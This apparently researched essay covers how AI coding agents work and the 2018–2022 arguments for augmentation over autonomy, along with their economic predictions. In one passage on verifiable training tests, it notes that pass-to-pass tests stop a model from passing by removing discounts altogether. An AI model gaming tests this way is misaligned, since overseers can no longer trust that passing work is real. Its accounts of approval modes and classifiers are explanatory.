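# AI agents after 2022 and the earlier case for augmentation over autonomy

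## Assistants, copilots and agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, pursues a goal over many steps with little or no help from a person. The model calls software tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. In late 2024, companies began to market agents as the next big advance in AI, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

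Agents revived an old dispute over whether AI should act for people or help them act. Some people want to hand over a whole task and get back a finished result. Others want the person to stay involved in the work so that they keep their skills, catch errors and answer for the outcome. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) traces the dispute to the 1990s, when the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether users should directly manipulate what they see on the screen or leave that to software intermediaries. Between 2018 and 2022, Shneiderman, Michael Jordan, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu and others again made the case for AI that helps people act.

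### One bug, three ways to fix it

An online shop, for example, is supposed to give a discount to members who spend more than $50. A programmer typed "or" instead of "and" in the rule, so the shop gives the discount to every member and to anyone who spends more than $50. A customer complains, and a developer has to fix the bug.

A chat assistant is a language model that answers one message at a time and leaves every action to the user. A developer with a faulty program finds the right file, copies the code into a chat window and describes the problem. The model replies with an explanation and perhaps a corrected line. The developer then pastes in the correction, runs the program and comes back if the fault persists. The first sample conversation that OpenAI (2022) published with ChatGPT follows this pattern. A user pastes in some faulty code, and the model asks for more context, then guesses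 that a channel (a pipe between two parts of the program) never closes and offers a line to close it. The pasted code already had such a line. Running the program would probably have exposed the bad advice, but only the user could run it.

A copilot works inside the editor where the developer is already typing. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes dimmed "ghost text" that appears at the cursor. The developer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or accept it one word at a time. Copilot also proposes repairs elsewhere in the file, and Microsoft's examples include the same mistake as the shop's, a comparison with "or" in place of "and". The developer still has to open the file, judge the suggestion and run the tests. In general, a copilot suggests steps within a person's work, while the person does the work and accepts or rejects each suggestion.

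With an agent, the developer can hand over the bug report itself and turn to other work, as in the service described in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. The agent works in its own temporary computing environment, where it searches the code, edits it and runs the automated tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the developer sees a draft of the change, status messages as the work proceeds, and finally a request for review. The developer can then approve the change or write a comment asking the agent for more work.

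Product names don't reliably show whether a system is an assistant, a copilot or an agent. GitHub sells both ghost-text code suggestions and a cloud agent as "Copilot", and Mitchell and colleagues found the word "agent" applied to everything from single prompt-and-response systems to multi-step customer support. It is more useful to ask who chooses the next step and who carries it out.

### The agent loop

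Inside an agent, the language model still only produces text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a message and control goes back to the user.

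For the discount bug the loop would go roughly like this:

1. Goal. The developer writes that members are getting the discount on small orders. The developer can also set limits here, such as which commands the agent may run without asking.
2. Plan. The model breaks the job into parts: reproduce the fault, find the rule, correct it, test it. The developer can ask to see the plan before the agent edits anything, and change it.
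3. Tool call. The model requests an action, say running the tests. The harness either carries it out at once or asks the developer first.
4. Result. The output, perhaps one failed test in the discount rule, joins the prompt. The developer can read it too.
5. Revision. The model picks its next action in light of the result. It opens the file, swaps "or" for "and" and runs the tests again, and if something else now breaks it tries another repair. The developer can interrupt, or type a correction for the model to read before its next step.
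6. Stop. The model reports that it has finished or that it needs more information. The developer reviews the work, then keeps it, undoes it or asks for changes.

How much of this a person sees depends on the settings. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a coding agent with a manual mode that prompts the developer before every file edit and command. In its automatic mode, a second model, used as a classifier, screens most actions and blocks risky ones without prompting the developer. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in automatic mode by default. The developer can press Escape to stop a run at any time. Saved copies of files let the developer reverse edits, but not changes to remote databases or live services, so the developer has to step in before the tool call to prevent those.

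An agent usually stops when its model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes. Some harnesses also set a hard limit. GitHub, for example, ends any session of its cloud agent that reaches 59 minutes.

Revision matters most for long tasks. Suppose each action has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the job. A run of 100 actions then succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that uses test results to find and fix its mistakes is more likely to succeed, at least when the tests can catch those mistakes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses "ground truth" from the environment at each step and warns that errors can compound without it. Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, and uses "workflow" for those in which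 a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

Agents that operate a web browser or a desktop run the same loop as programming agents, but on images of the screen. Shome and colleagues describe one model that reads the state of the screen, a language model that generates a command, and a controller that imitates a person's input.

### What made the loop workable

The loop was public before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022 Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had language models alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up on Wikipedia, and found that this reduced invented facts and the spread of early errors. Before agents could work for an hour on somebody's software, models also had to get better at using tools, take in far more text, and train on tasks where a machine could check the outcome.

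*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of tool use into overlapping phases. In 2022 and 2023, developers explained the tools in the prompt without changing the model, which was flexible but slow, costly and brittle on complex tasks. In 2023 and 2024, they trained models on examples of correct tool use, in one case with thousands of real software interfaces. But imitating examples gave models little practice in exploring or recovering from errors, and from 2024 researchers increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

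Longer context mattered because the loop's record keeps growing. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (short chunks of text). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. In June 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens, or about 20 pages by that measure, which a few long files would have filled. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023. Commercial models cannot have kept up that pace for long, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model page from September 2026, lists a window of 1 million tokens, though that is still about 2,500 pages.

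When the context window fills up, the harness compacts the record by replacing the conversation so far with a shorter version. Bolin writes that OpenAI's agent at first did this only when the user entered a command, and later did it automatically. Compaction lets a run continue beyond the window's limit, but the user loses some control. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may drop out of the summary. A developer who said at the start "leave the payment code alone" probably can't rely on the agent keeping that instruction throughout a long run. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

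The change in training may have mattered most. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by having people rank alternative replies by quality, then pushing the model toward the kind they preferred. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that this process had "currently no source of truth". Because the rankings recorded what people liked, they could easily favor code that did not run.

Software can be checked more strictly. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) builds each training task from a description, a working copy of a project and two kinds of test. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail at the start and must pass at the end, while "pass-to-pass" tests must keep passing. For the shop, a fail-to-pass test would place a $20 order from a member and expect no discount. A pass-to-pass test would check that the same member still gets a discount on an $80 order, so that a model could not pass by removing discounts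 altogether.

With such tests, training can reward a whole run instead of a single reply. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as a policy π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the entire run, so an early decision to open the right file can earn credit for a success fifty steps later. But on long tasks one small error can spoil the run, which leaves few successes to learn from. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the files and the conversation after every turn so that new attempts can start from a promising midpoint. On three benchmarks of long coding tasks, a model scored 13.9 points higher when trained this way than when trained with a standard reinforcement learning method.

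Developers now produce automatically checkable tasks in bulk. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) turns real software projects into 10,159 exercises in which an agent must rebuild the project from a written specification. A verifier scores each attempt between 0 and 1, and an exercise counts as valid only if the original project scores 1 and the untouched workspace scores 0. A large model attempted each exercise five times, and the researchers discarded the low-scoring runs and trained a much smaller model on the rest. The smaller model's score on a benchmark of building whole projects rose from 23.8% to 46.4%. It gained between 1.3 and 6.4 points on fixing problems in existing projects, so the skill carried over only in part. This training was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it depended just as much on an automatic check.

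This kind of training favours work that a machine can check. Tests can confirm that the discount rule works, but it is harder to test whether the repair suits the rest of the shop's system. Anthropic recommends agents for programming because tests can verify the code, but still calls human review crucial for checking that the code suits the wider system.

### Autonomy, control, automation and augmentation

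Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without human input, and it is easily confused with capability. To separate the two, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine giving an agent the same research request at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools and computer each time. They name each level after the user's role. At the operator level, where they place copilots, the user does the research and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, an approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck, and an observer watches. Because the agent's abilities are the same at every level, they treat autonomy as a decision its developers make. This seems right, though capability still limits that decision, since a developer can hardly offer the observer's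 role with a model that fails halfway through the task.

How far autonomy has advanced depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, puts fully autonomous agents in the future. Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Coding agents routinely write and run code, so whether they meet that definition depends on how tight their constraints are.

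Human control is a person's practical ability to direct, inspect, stop and undo what a system does. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people give up control as a system gains autonomy. But two agents can work equally long without help while only one keeps a readable log, stops on command and lets its user reverse the result. Critics and builders of agents disagree about whether good design can keep control high as autonomy rises.

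Automation is the use of AI to do a task in place of a person. Augmentation is the use of AI to make a person better at a task or able to do a new one. Autonomy is a property of a system, whereas automation is something people do with a system, and either can occur without the other. GitHub suggests giving its cloud agent jobs that a team would otherwise never start for lack of people. The agent works alone but replaces nobody, and the team gets more done. Conversely, a firm with three copywriters might give one of them a chat assistant and dismiss the other two. The firm has then automated most of the work using a system with almost no autonomy.

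The spread of agents alone does not show whether AI has replaced people or helped them, and the critics' warnings need checking against what happened. Did the industry choose autonomy despite those warnings, or did it keep building tools that leave people in charge? Which of the critics' predictions came true, such as those about the reliability of autonomous systems, wages and the concentration of power? Did people keep using copilots once they could hand the whole job to an agent?

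## What the critics argued between 2018 and 2022, and what it predicts

The four main critical texts appeared between 2018 and early 2022, before ChatGPT and before anyone could give an agent a bug report and turn to other work. At the time, companies mostly used AI to recognize speech and images, translate text and recommend products. The critics mainly objected to the goal of building machines that match people and work without them, rather than to any product.

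### Imitating people or building infrastructure

Michael Jordan, a researcher in machine learning and statistics, published an essay in 2018 and republished it in 2019 with comments from other scholars. Jordan complained that people used "AI" for three different projects. Human-imitative AI aims to build a machine with human-like intelligence. Intelligence augmentation uses computers to extend what people can do, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure is a society-wide system of data, computation, people and markets that supports human decisions, for instance in transport or medicine. Public discussion was mostly about imitation, but Jordan thought the other two mattered more.

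Defenders of imitation argue that a machine as clever as a person could work out the augmentation and the infrastructure for us. Jordan replied that such a machine is neither necessary nor sufficient. Engineers made chemical factories possible by combining chemistry, fluid mechanics and control theory into a new discipline, without first creating an artificial chemist to design them. And a car that drives as well as a person still leaves a city with traffic. Jordan expected a good transport system to look more like air traffic control than like a crowd of separate drivers.

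The chemist example shows that a branch of engineering can develop without an artificial engineer. Because no artificial chemist existed, the example can't show that using one would be a bad way to get a factory. Jordan's essay partly addresses this limitation by forecasting that computers would not match people's ability to reason abstractly about real situations "for the foreseeable future".

One commentator asked what could guide researchers other than the brain. Jordan replied by imagining Martians who study Earth for examples of intelligence worth copying. They would probably find the brain daunting, but they might notice that nearly every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. Many people make small local decisions, each with a little of the information, and nobody directs the whole supply. The resulting system adapts to bad weather and has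 worked for thousands of years. Jordan counted that as intelligence and wanted economics to join computer science and statistics as an equal partner in AI.

Jordan also gave the more practical example of an app that recommends the fastest route to the airport. The app helps its users when there are few of them, but when there are many, it sends them all down the same road and jams it. Some drivers have to take a slower road, and the app has no way to determine who is in a hurry that day. Jordan thought companies could never collect enough data to know, and that people would not want them to. He thought a better design was a market that coordinates drivers by letting each one decide whether to pay extra for the fast road when in a hurry or save the money for another day.

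### Automation without loss of control

Engineers have long described automation as a series of levels, and Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 version has ten. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 up, the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterward. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Copilot's ghost text is at about level 4, a coding agent that asks before every edit is at level 5, and the same agent in automatic mode is at about level 7.

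In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objected that on this ladder every gain in automation reduces human control. The car industry built the same trade-off into its six levels of self-driving. Shneiderman replaced the ladder with a graph that has automation on one axis and human control on the other, so a designer can try to increase both. In an elevator, for example, passengers choose a floor and watch their progress, and firefighters can override it, while the doors, the safety brakes and the coordination with other elevators need no operator.

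Shneiderman works through the plane's four corners with a hospital device that gives patients pain medicine:

- A drip bag that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control.
- A machine that sets the dose from body sensors has more automation, but the patient still has no say, and the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels.
- A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control with little automation. It needs a lockout of several minutes between doses to prevent an overdose.
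- The design that Shneiderman prefers keeps the trigger and adds software that adapts the dose to the patient and the illness. It explains to the patient why there is a limit, and staff in a control center watch over hundreds of the devices.

Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complex, poorly understood work in changing conditions, which seems to cover much of what people now give to agents. He would leave airbags and pacemakers to automation because they have to act faster than a person can decide, and piano playing to people because they want to do it themselves. Routine, predictable tasks can also move toward machine control once a design has been shown to work.

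Too much automation and too much human control are both dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Shneiderman blames excessive automation for the crashes that followed. Excessive human control also kills people, and engineers guard against it with interlocks, such as the one that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

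The plane rests on the view that people who oversee an autonomous machine are unsure what it will do next, so they spend more effort watching it and often perform worse. Shneiderman also cites the roboticist Robin Murphy's "law" that every robotic system falls short of the autonomy its builders intended and leaves people without good ways to step in.

### Displacement and new tasks

The economists among the critics were more concerned with pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, described production as a collection of tasks. Automation moves some tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect), which pushes down labor's share of income, the part of output that goes to workers as pay. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect), which pushes that share up.

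A falling share does not always mean falling wages:

labor share = (wage × number of workers) / output = wage / output per worker

Suppose workers receive 60% of output, and automation raises output per worker by 10% and wages by 4%. The average worker earns more, but workers' share of output falls to 60% × 1.04 / 1.10, or about 56.7%. Whether wages rise at all depends on how much more productive the machines are. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) worried most about "so-so" automation, in which a machine is just good enough to adopt and hardly better than the person it replaces. Workers lose the task, and the economy gains too little to create much demand for them elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo expected AI to bring a lot of this because it was moving into tasks people already do well, like recognizing speech.

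In the past, new tasks made up for much of the work lost to automation. Farm machinery cut farm employment from the late nineteenth century, while factories and offices created enough new kinds of work that total demand for labor rose. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that over the three decades before 2019, automation displaced workers in the United States faster than before, new tasks added less work, and employment grew more slowly as a result. AI could in principle create tasks too. One of their examples is software that tracks how each pupil responds to different ways of teaching. Schools could then offer individual instruction, which would require more teachers.

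New work is hard to measure, however. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. In the same data, the share of labor in titles added during the previous decade rose from 3.8% in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000. But the economist Lin, using a different catalog of job titles as the baseline for each decade, found that the share fell from 8.2% to 4.4% between the same two years. Anyone measuring whether AI is creating new tasks fast enough will face the same problem.

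In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) uses the 60% figure to argue that most economic value comes from new work. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had enormous productivity and a life of leisure, but they would still have had clay pots, horse-drawn carts and no modern medicine. In his second example, Jeff Bezos could have cut costs a little by putting robot cashiers in existing bookstores. Amazon instead gave customers a far larger selection, reviews from other readers and a shop that never closed.

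The Daedalus story depends on which jobs the machines do. They include weaving and pottery but not inventing. If the machines could also invent, the Greeks might have had antibiotics, and total automation would look much better. Brynjolfsson does discuss invention, but as something tools help people do.

Brynjolfsson worries more about bargaining power. Workers whose knowledge is essential to a company can ask for more pay and a say in decisions. When that knowledge moves into a machine, the company can own it, and the workers lose that bargaining power. A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but the recipients would have no leverage if the owners changed their minds. The trap in the title is that concentrated wealth brings concentrated political power, and those without power have no way to improve their position. Brynjolfsson still expects human-like AI to bring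 great wealth and more robust, flexible machine intelligence.

### Why companies might automate too much

Brynjolfsson thinks three groups have reasons not to choose augmentation, even if it is worth more. Technologists like to copy human abilities because a person is proof that the task is possible, which makes it a safe project to give a graduate student. Managers find it easy to replace a person with a machine in a task they already understand and can measure, and labor is the largest cost at almost every company. Policymakers have made labor expensive through taxes. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains.

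Brynjolfsson illustrates this with two ventures that each use AI to earn a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the first also generates payroll taxes and income taxes from its workers. The example shows a difference in government revenue, but it does not prove that owners do better without employees. For that claim, Brynjolfsson relies on the fact that labor is taxed at higher effective rates than equipment.

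Acemoglu and Restrepo add several ways the market for innovation can go wrong. Researchers and companies tend to crowd into whichever approach is already ahead, even if another would be more productive. Wages can also exceed what labor costs society. Suppose a company pays a worker $30 an hour, the worker's time would be worth $20 in its next best use, and a machine can do the job for $25. The company saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but society loses $5. New tasks may also need things that nobody is supplying, such as money to hire extra teachers. And they think Silicon Valley's culture treats humans as the fallible part of any process. They concede that they have no definitive evidence that research money was going to the wrong kind of AI, but argue that nothing in the market guarantees the right balance.

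### The case against autonomous general intelligence

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticized the stated aims of the leading laboratories. OpenAI's mission statement, for example, included the phrase "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The seven signatories, including Jordan, called this program "actually existing AI" and said it combined competition with humans, autonomy and centralization.

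These critics considered human performance a poor target because it leads developers to spend money on things people already do and neglect what neither people nor machines can do alone. Video calls, for example, are very useful but don't reproduce any human ability. The critics' example of good AI was DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this, and the results help medical researchers. The critics also thought it odd to invest in a substitute for labor when the investment would make labor plentiful by putting people out of work.

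The critics' objection to autonomy starts from the view that human intelligence is social. Early humans made slow progress in toolmaking until they had institutions for sharing and remembering what they learned. A machine should likewise do better by drawing on outside knowledge than by working alone. A machine that pursues a fixed goal without correction also runs into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once somebody optimizes for it. Social networks that maximize clicks, for example, are optimizing something that correlates poorly with customer satisfaction.

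This argument applies better to an isolated machine than to the agents that came later. An agent that reads documentation, runs tests and asks its user a question keeps drawing on outside knowledge, even if it works for an hour without supervision. If such agents do well, that would be evidence against the critics' view of unsupervised work, but hardly any against their view that intelligence is social.

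The critics thought centralization followed from the other two commitments. If developers prove a machine's intelligence by how much it does alone, they will put as much money as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. The critics instead wanted many different projects that help people cooperate, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation. They thought approaches like OpenAI's work on Copilot partly escaped these commitments, because they gave up on autonomy but still tried to reproduce human skills.

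### Forecasts and advice

Much of this is advice. Jordan asked researchers to retire the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person. Shneiderman told designers to aim for both high human control and high automation. Siddarth and colleagues wanted companies to measure and report how their technology affects the distribution of power, and Brynjolfsson wanted governments to stop taxing work more heavily than capital. Companies and governments that ignored this advice created a test of the forecasts behind it, because warnings about what autonomous systems will do are easier to check once the systems exist. Ignoring the advice did not show that it was bad.

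Few of the forecasts have dates. Shneiderman set 2040 as a target for reliable, safe and trustworthy self-driving cars, but only as something good design could achieve. An undated forecast that something will not happen fails as soon as it happens, but a forecast that returns will diminish or wages will fall can always come true later, so four years of agents can weaken it without disproving it. Some of the critics' claims also depend on what would have happened if companies had chosen differently. Nobody can observe how rich the world would be if the laboratories had spent their money on augmentation, so the best available evidence comes from places where companies tried both approaches.

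The critics' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they were not fully independent of one another. Acemoglu and Jordan signed the same paper in 2021, Shneiderman cited Jordan's essay with approval, and Acemoglu and Restrepo thanked Brynjolfsson for comments. Their disagreements are often more useful because they show which observations would distinguish their explanations.

### Claims about what companies build and what works

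Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu both argued that incentives, left alone, will lead companies to invest too much in automation and too little in augmentation. Evidence for this would be companies putting most of their effort into replacing people while tools that would do more good go unbuilt. The claim would be weaker if companies built just as much for workers to use because customers paid for it, without any subsidy or tax change. Spending totals alone cannot settle this, because "too much" means more than would be best for society. Siddarth and colleagues accept that incentives are part of the problem but put more of the blame on the vision of autonomous intelligence. If they are right, companies will keep pursuing autonomy even where it loses money, whereas if profit is the main cause, they will drop it when customers do. The difference is one of emphasis, since Acemoglu also listed Silicon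 Valley's culture among the causes in 2019.

Jordan's imitation claim is that success at human-imitative AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful augmentation or infrastructure. Read strictly, it is almost impossible to refute, because search engines already provide useful augmentation without being human-like. His example of building an artificial chemist in order to get a factory suggests a more testable version, that imitation is a poor route to the other two goals. This version would gain support if useful systems came mainly from specialized engineering, or if human-like models left problems such as traffic and medical records unsolved. It would lose support if general-purpose models designed the infrastructure themselves or beat specialized tools at helping people.

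Jordan's forecast about abstract reasoning needs a separate test. Computers might come to reason about real situations as well as people do, which would refute the forecast, and still fail to produce a working transport system.

The difficulty claim is that automating whole jobs is very hard and that systems built to be autonomous will be brittle. The part about jobs comes from Brynjolfsson. AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but the job has 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock found many in which machine learning could do some of the tasks, but none in which it could do all of them. An occupation that companies leave entirely to machines would count against the claim, as would agents that reliably finish long, unfamiliar jobs without help. Systems that do well on separate tasks but break down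 when the tasks are combined or conditions change would support it.

Companies can also cut jobs without fully automating any job, as when a firm gives one copywriter a chat assistant and dismisses the other two. The count of 950 occupations is therefore a poor guide to how many people will keep their jobs.

The critics contradict each other on brittleness. Siddarth and colleagues expect the pursuit of human parity to produce brittle technology. Brynjolfsson writes that narrow systems fail when something unexpected happens, while human-like intelligence excels in those situations. If general-purpose agents cope with surprises better than specialized software does, that would support Brynjolfsson's view.

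Shneiderman claims that systems with high automation and high human control will be more reliable and more widely adopted than autonomous ones. He supports the point about adoption mostly with examples and an assertion that most consumers, supervisors, physicians and pilots "are not interested in computer autonomy". He cites no survey for this. The claim predicts that, among agents that do equally long tasks, those whose users can inspect, stop and reverse the work will make fewer serious mistakes and attract more users. It would be evidence against the claim if people switched off the approval prompts, stopped reading the logs and got results that were no worse. The more reliable system may also not be the more widely adopted one, because people may prefer convenience to safety.

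Shneiderman acknowledged that researchers still needed objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, people could credit any successful product with high human control. If an elevator qualifies, though its passengers choose a floor and little else, then an agent that takes a goal and has a stop button might qualify too. A fair test has to measure control before anyone knows how well the system works, and it has to exclude fast or routine tasks, where Shneiderman accepts full machine control.

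Unlike the other critics, Shneiderman considers the old choice between artificial intelligence and augmentation as pointless as arguing about iron horses versus horses. Jordan and Brynjolfsson base their arguments on a version of that choice, and later writers have questioned whether anyone can distinguish one option from the other.

### Claims about value, pay and power

Brynjolfsson argues, as do Siddarth and colleagues, that augmentation creates more economic value than automation, whose returns diminish. If they are right, companies that use AI to offer something new will gain more than companies that use it to do the same work with fewer people, and the gains from replacing workers will shrink as replacement spreads. Large, continuing gains from replacement would be evidence against this claim. So would machines that make discoveries or design new products with little human help, since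 the Daedalus story assumes that automation only makes old things cheaper.

Siddarth and colleagues compare the diminishing returns to the "uncanny valley", the range in which a nearly lifelike robot makes people uneasy. A machine far below human level replaces nobody, and improving it helps. Near human level, it replaces people for little gain. Well above that level, improvements help again. They conclude that trying to surpass people directs effort to the least productive range. But by the same reasoning, a technology that passed through that range quickly would do less damage, so the speed of progress matters more than they allow. Acemoglu and Restrepo make a less sweeping argument. They expect poor returns from so-so automation but accept that better automation can raise productivity a great deal.

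The distribution claim is that automation weakens workers' bargaining power and lowers their share of income. Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson give different reasons for it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers labor's share, and the open question is whether new tasks offset the fall. Classifying a technology as "automation" because labor's share fell is circular. Brynjolfsson adds that workers lose influence over decisions in companies and in politics, which could happen even if their pay doesn't fall.

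The best evidence would compare similar occupations or industries. If the claim is right, pay and labor's share of income should fall where companies use AI to replace people, relative to where they do not. If neither falls by comparison, that would count against the claim. A falling national share is weaker evidence, because the US share was falling long before language models, and Siddarth and colleagues note that the automation of those decades did not rely on what people now call AI. According to the subtitle of *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, job losses show up before job creation, so losses by 2026 would support the claim for the early years but would not show whether new work follows.

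The distribution claim is also in tension with the difficulty claim. The more brittle autonomous systems are, the fewer people they can replace, and the more bargaining power workers keep. Both claims can be true at once mainly if companies adopt machines that are barely good enough, which is the so-so automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo feared.

Finally, Siddarth and colleagues argue that pursuing autonomous general intelligence concentrates capital and decisions in few hands. Their main example is Microsoft's investment of $1 billion, through OpenAI, in the language model GPT-3, which had a staff of about 150. They compare this ratio, nearly $7 million per employee, to that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. Their claim would be supported if a few companies controlled a growing share of the money, the computing power and the decisions about how people may use AI. It would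 be weakened if many independent developers had comparable systems, or if users had a real say in how those systems work.

Concentration alone would not show that autonomy caused it. Brynjolfsson attributes concentration to knowledge moving from people's heads into machines that somebody owns, and a chat assistant could cause that as well as an agent could. Training a large model is also expensive whatever the model is for. If the market for copilots were as concentrated as the market for agents, ownership and cost would explain the concentration better than the pursuit of autonomy.

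## Whether automation and augmentation can be told apart

Several of these tests depend on whether a company used AI to replace people or to help them, and the answer can change with what one counts. Suppose each insurance claim takes a caseworker ten hours, one for each of ten tasks. An agent that takes over four of the tasks has automated 40% of the work. It has also helped the caseworkers, who now need six hours per claim and process 67% more claims in the same time.

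The number of caseworkers the office needs depends on demand. It used to handle 100 cases a month with 1,000 hours of human work, or 10 hours per case. Each case now takes 6 hours. If demand rises 20%, the office needs 120 × 6 = 720 hours, and employment falls 28%. Employment rises only if demand grows by more than about 67%, because 10/6 is about 1.67. If demand doubles, the office needs 1,200 hours, 20% more than before.

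At a Brookings Institution event in 2022, Brynjolfsson listed six factors that decide whether a technology raises or lowers wages. One was price elasticity, or how strongly demand responds to price. Jet engines made flying cheaper, and people flew so much more that total spending on air travel rose. The office would need a similar response to add jobs. If wages were its only cost, the agent were free and customers got the whole saving, the price of a case would fall 40%. Customers would then have to buy 67% more cases just to keep total spending and jobs at their old levels. In practice, agents cost money and owners keep some of the saving, so demand has to respond more strongly than that.

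Supervision also changes the result. If a caseworker spends half an hour checking each of the agent's four tasks, a case takes eight hours. Employment then falls by only 4% when demand rises by 20%, and it grows if demand rises by more than 25%.

Pay depends on which four tasks the agent takes over. If those tasks need years of experience, the office can hire novices for the rest. If they are filing and form-filling, the remaining work needs more expertise, on average, than the original job did.

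### Who gains when a machine copies a skill

In *The Turing Transformation*, the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) use this dependence on tasks and workers to argue against Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu. They argue that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation", so who will benefit is hard to predict from whether an engineer aims to copy human ability or extend it. They start from a model of Acemoglu's in which a product requires two tasks, one that takes a special skill and one that anybody can do. They replace his assumption that every worker has the special skill with the assumption that most do not.

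Some invented numbers show why this matters. In a two-hour shift, a specialist does both tasks and produces goods worth $100. Two other workers are too slow at the skilled task to be worth hiring, so they each earn $60 elsewhere during those two hours. Then AI takes over the skilled task, and all three people can spend the whole shift on the easy task. That would double each person's output to $200, but splitting the tasks between people and AI loses 30% of it, leaving $140. The AI costs $56 per worker, which leaves $84. If companies have to compete for workers, each person can earn up to $84. That is less than the $100 the specialist could earn before but more than the $60 the other two each earned, and the group's maximum income rises from $220 to $252.

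If everybody is a specialist, as Acemoglu assumed, nobody gains. Companies would rather keep the specialists, since $100 is more than $84, but they can threaten to use the AI and pay the outside wage of $60. That would leave them $24 per worker, so a specialist can no longer demand more than $76, and pay can fall even if no company automates anything.

The better result also depends on competition for workers. If companies could hire all three people at $60, total pay would be only $180. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI may have enough market power to keep the gains, and they present their argument as plausible rather than proven.

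Agrawal and colleagues give the example of London taxi drivers, most of whom studied for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Phone maps copied that skill, which hurt the drivers but let almost anyone with a car do similar work. AI that diagnoses illness could likewise hurt doctors and help nurses. By contrast, computers and the internet did things that people could not, yet they mainly benefited educated workers and reduced the number of middle-wage jobs. Agrawal and colleagues admit that many people would call computers automation, and they take this disagreement as further evidence that the labels are unreliable.

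Economists have called the same tool both automation and augmentation. In one call center, AI suggested replies to customer service agents as they talked to customers. Agrawal and colleagues call this automation because the software did what skilled agents already do. In his essay in *Navigating the Future of Work* (Brynjolfsson, Thierer and Acemoglu, 2024), Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of the tool, calls it augmentation because a person stayed in charge of the call. Both sides agree that less experienced workers gained the most.

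Such gains for the less skilled may not last. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In the model, inequality among workers often falls at first as the machine improves, and then rises.

### Whether the overall direction still matters

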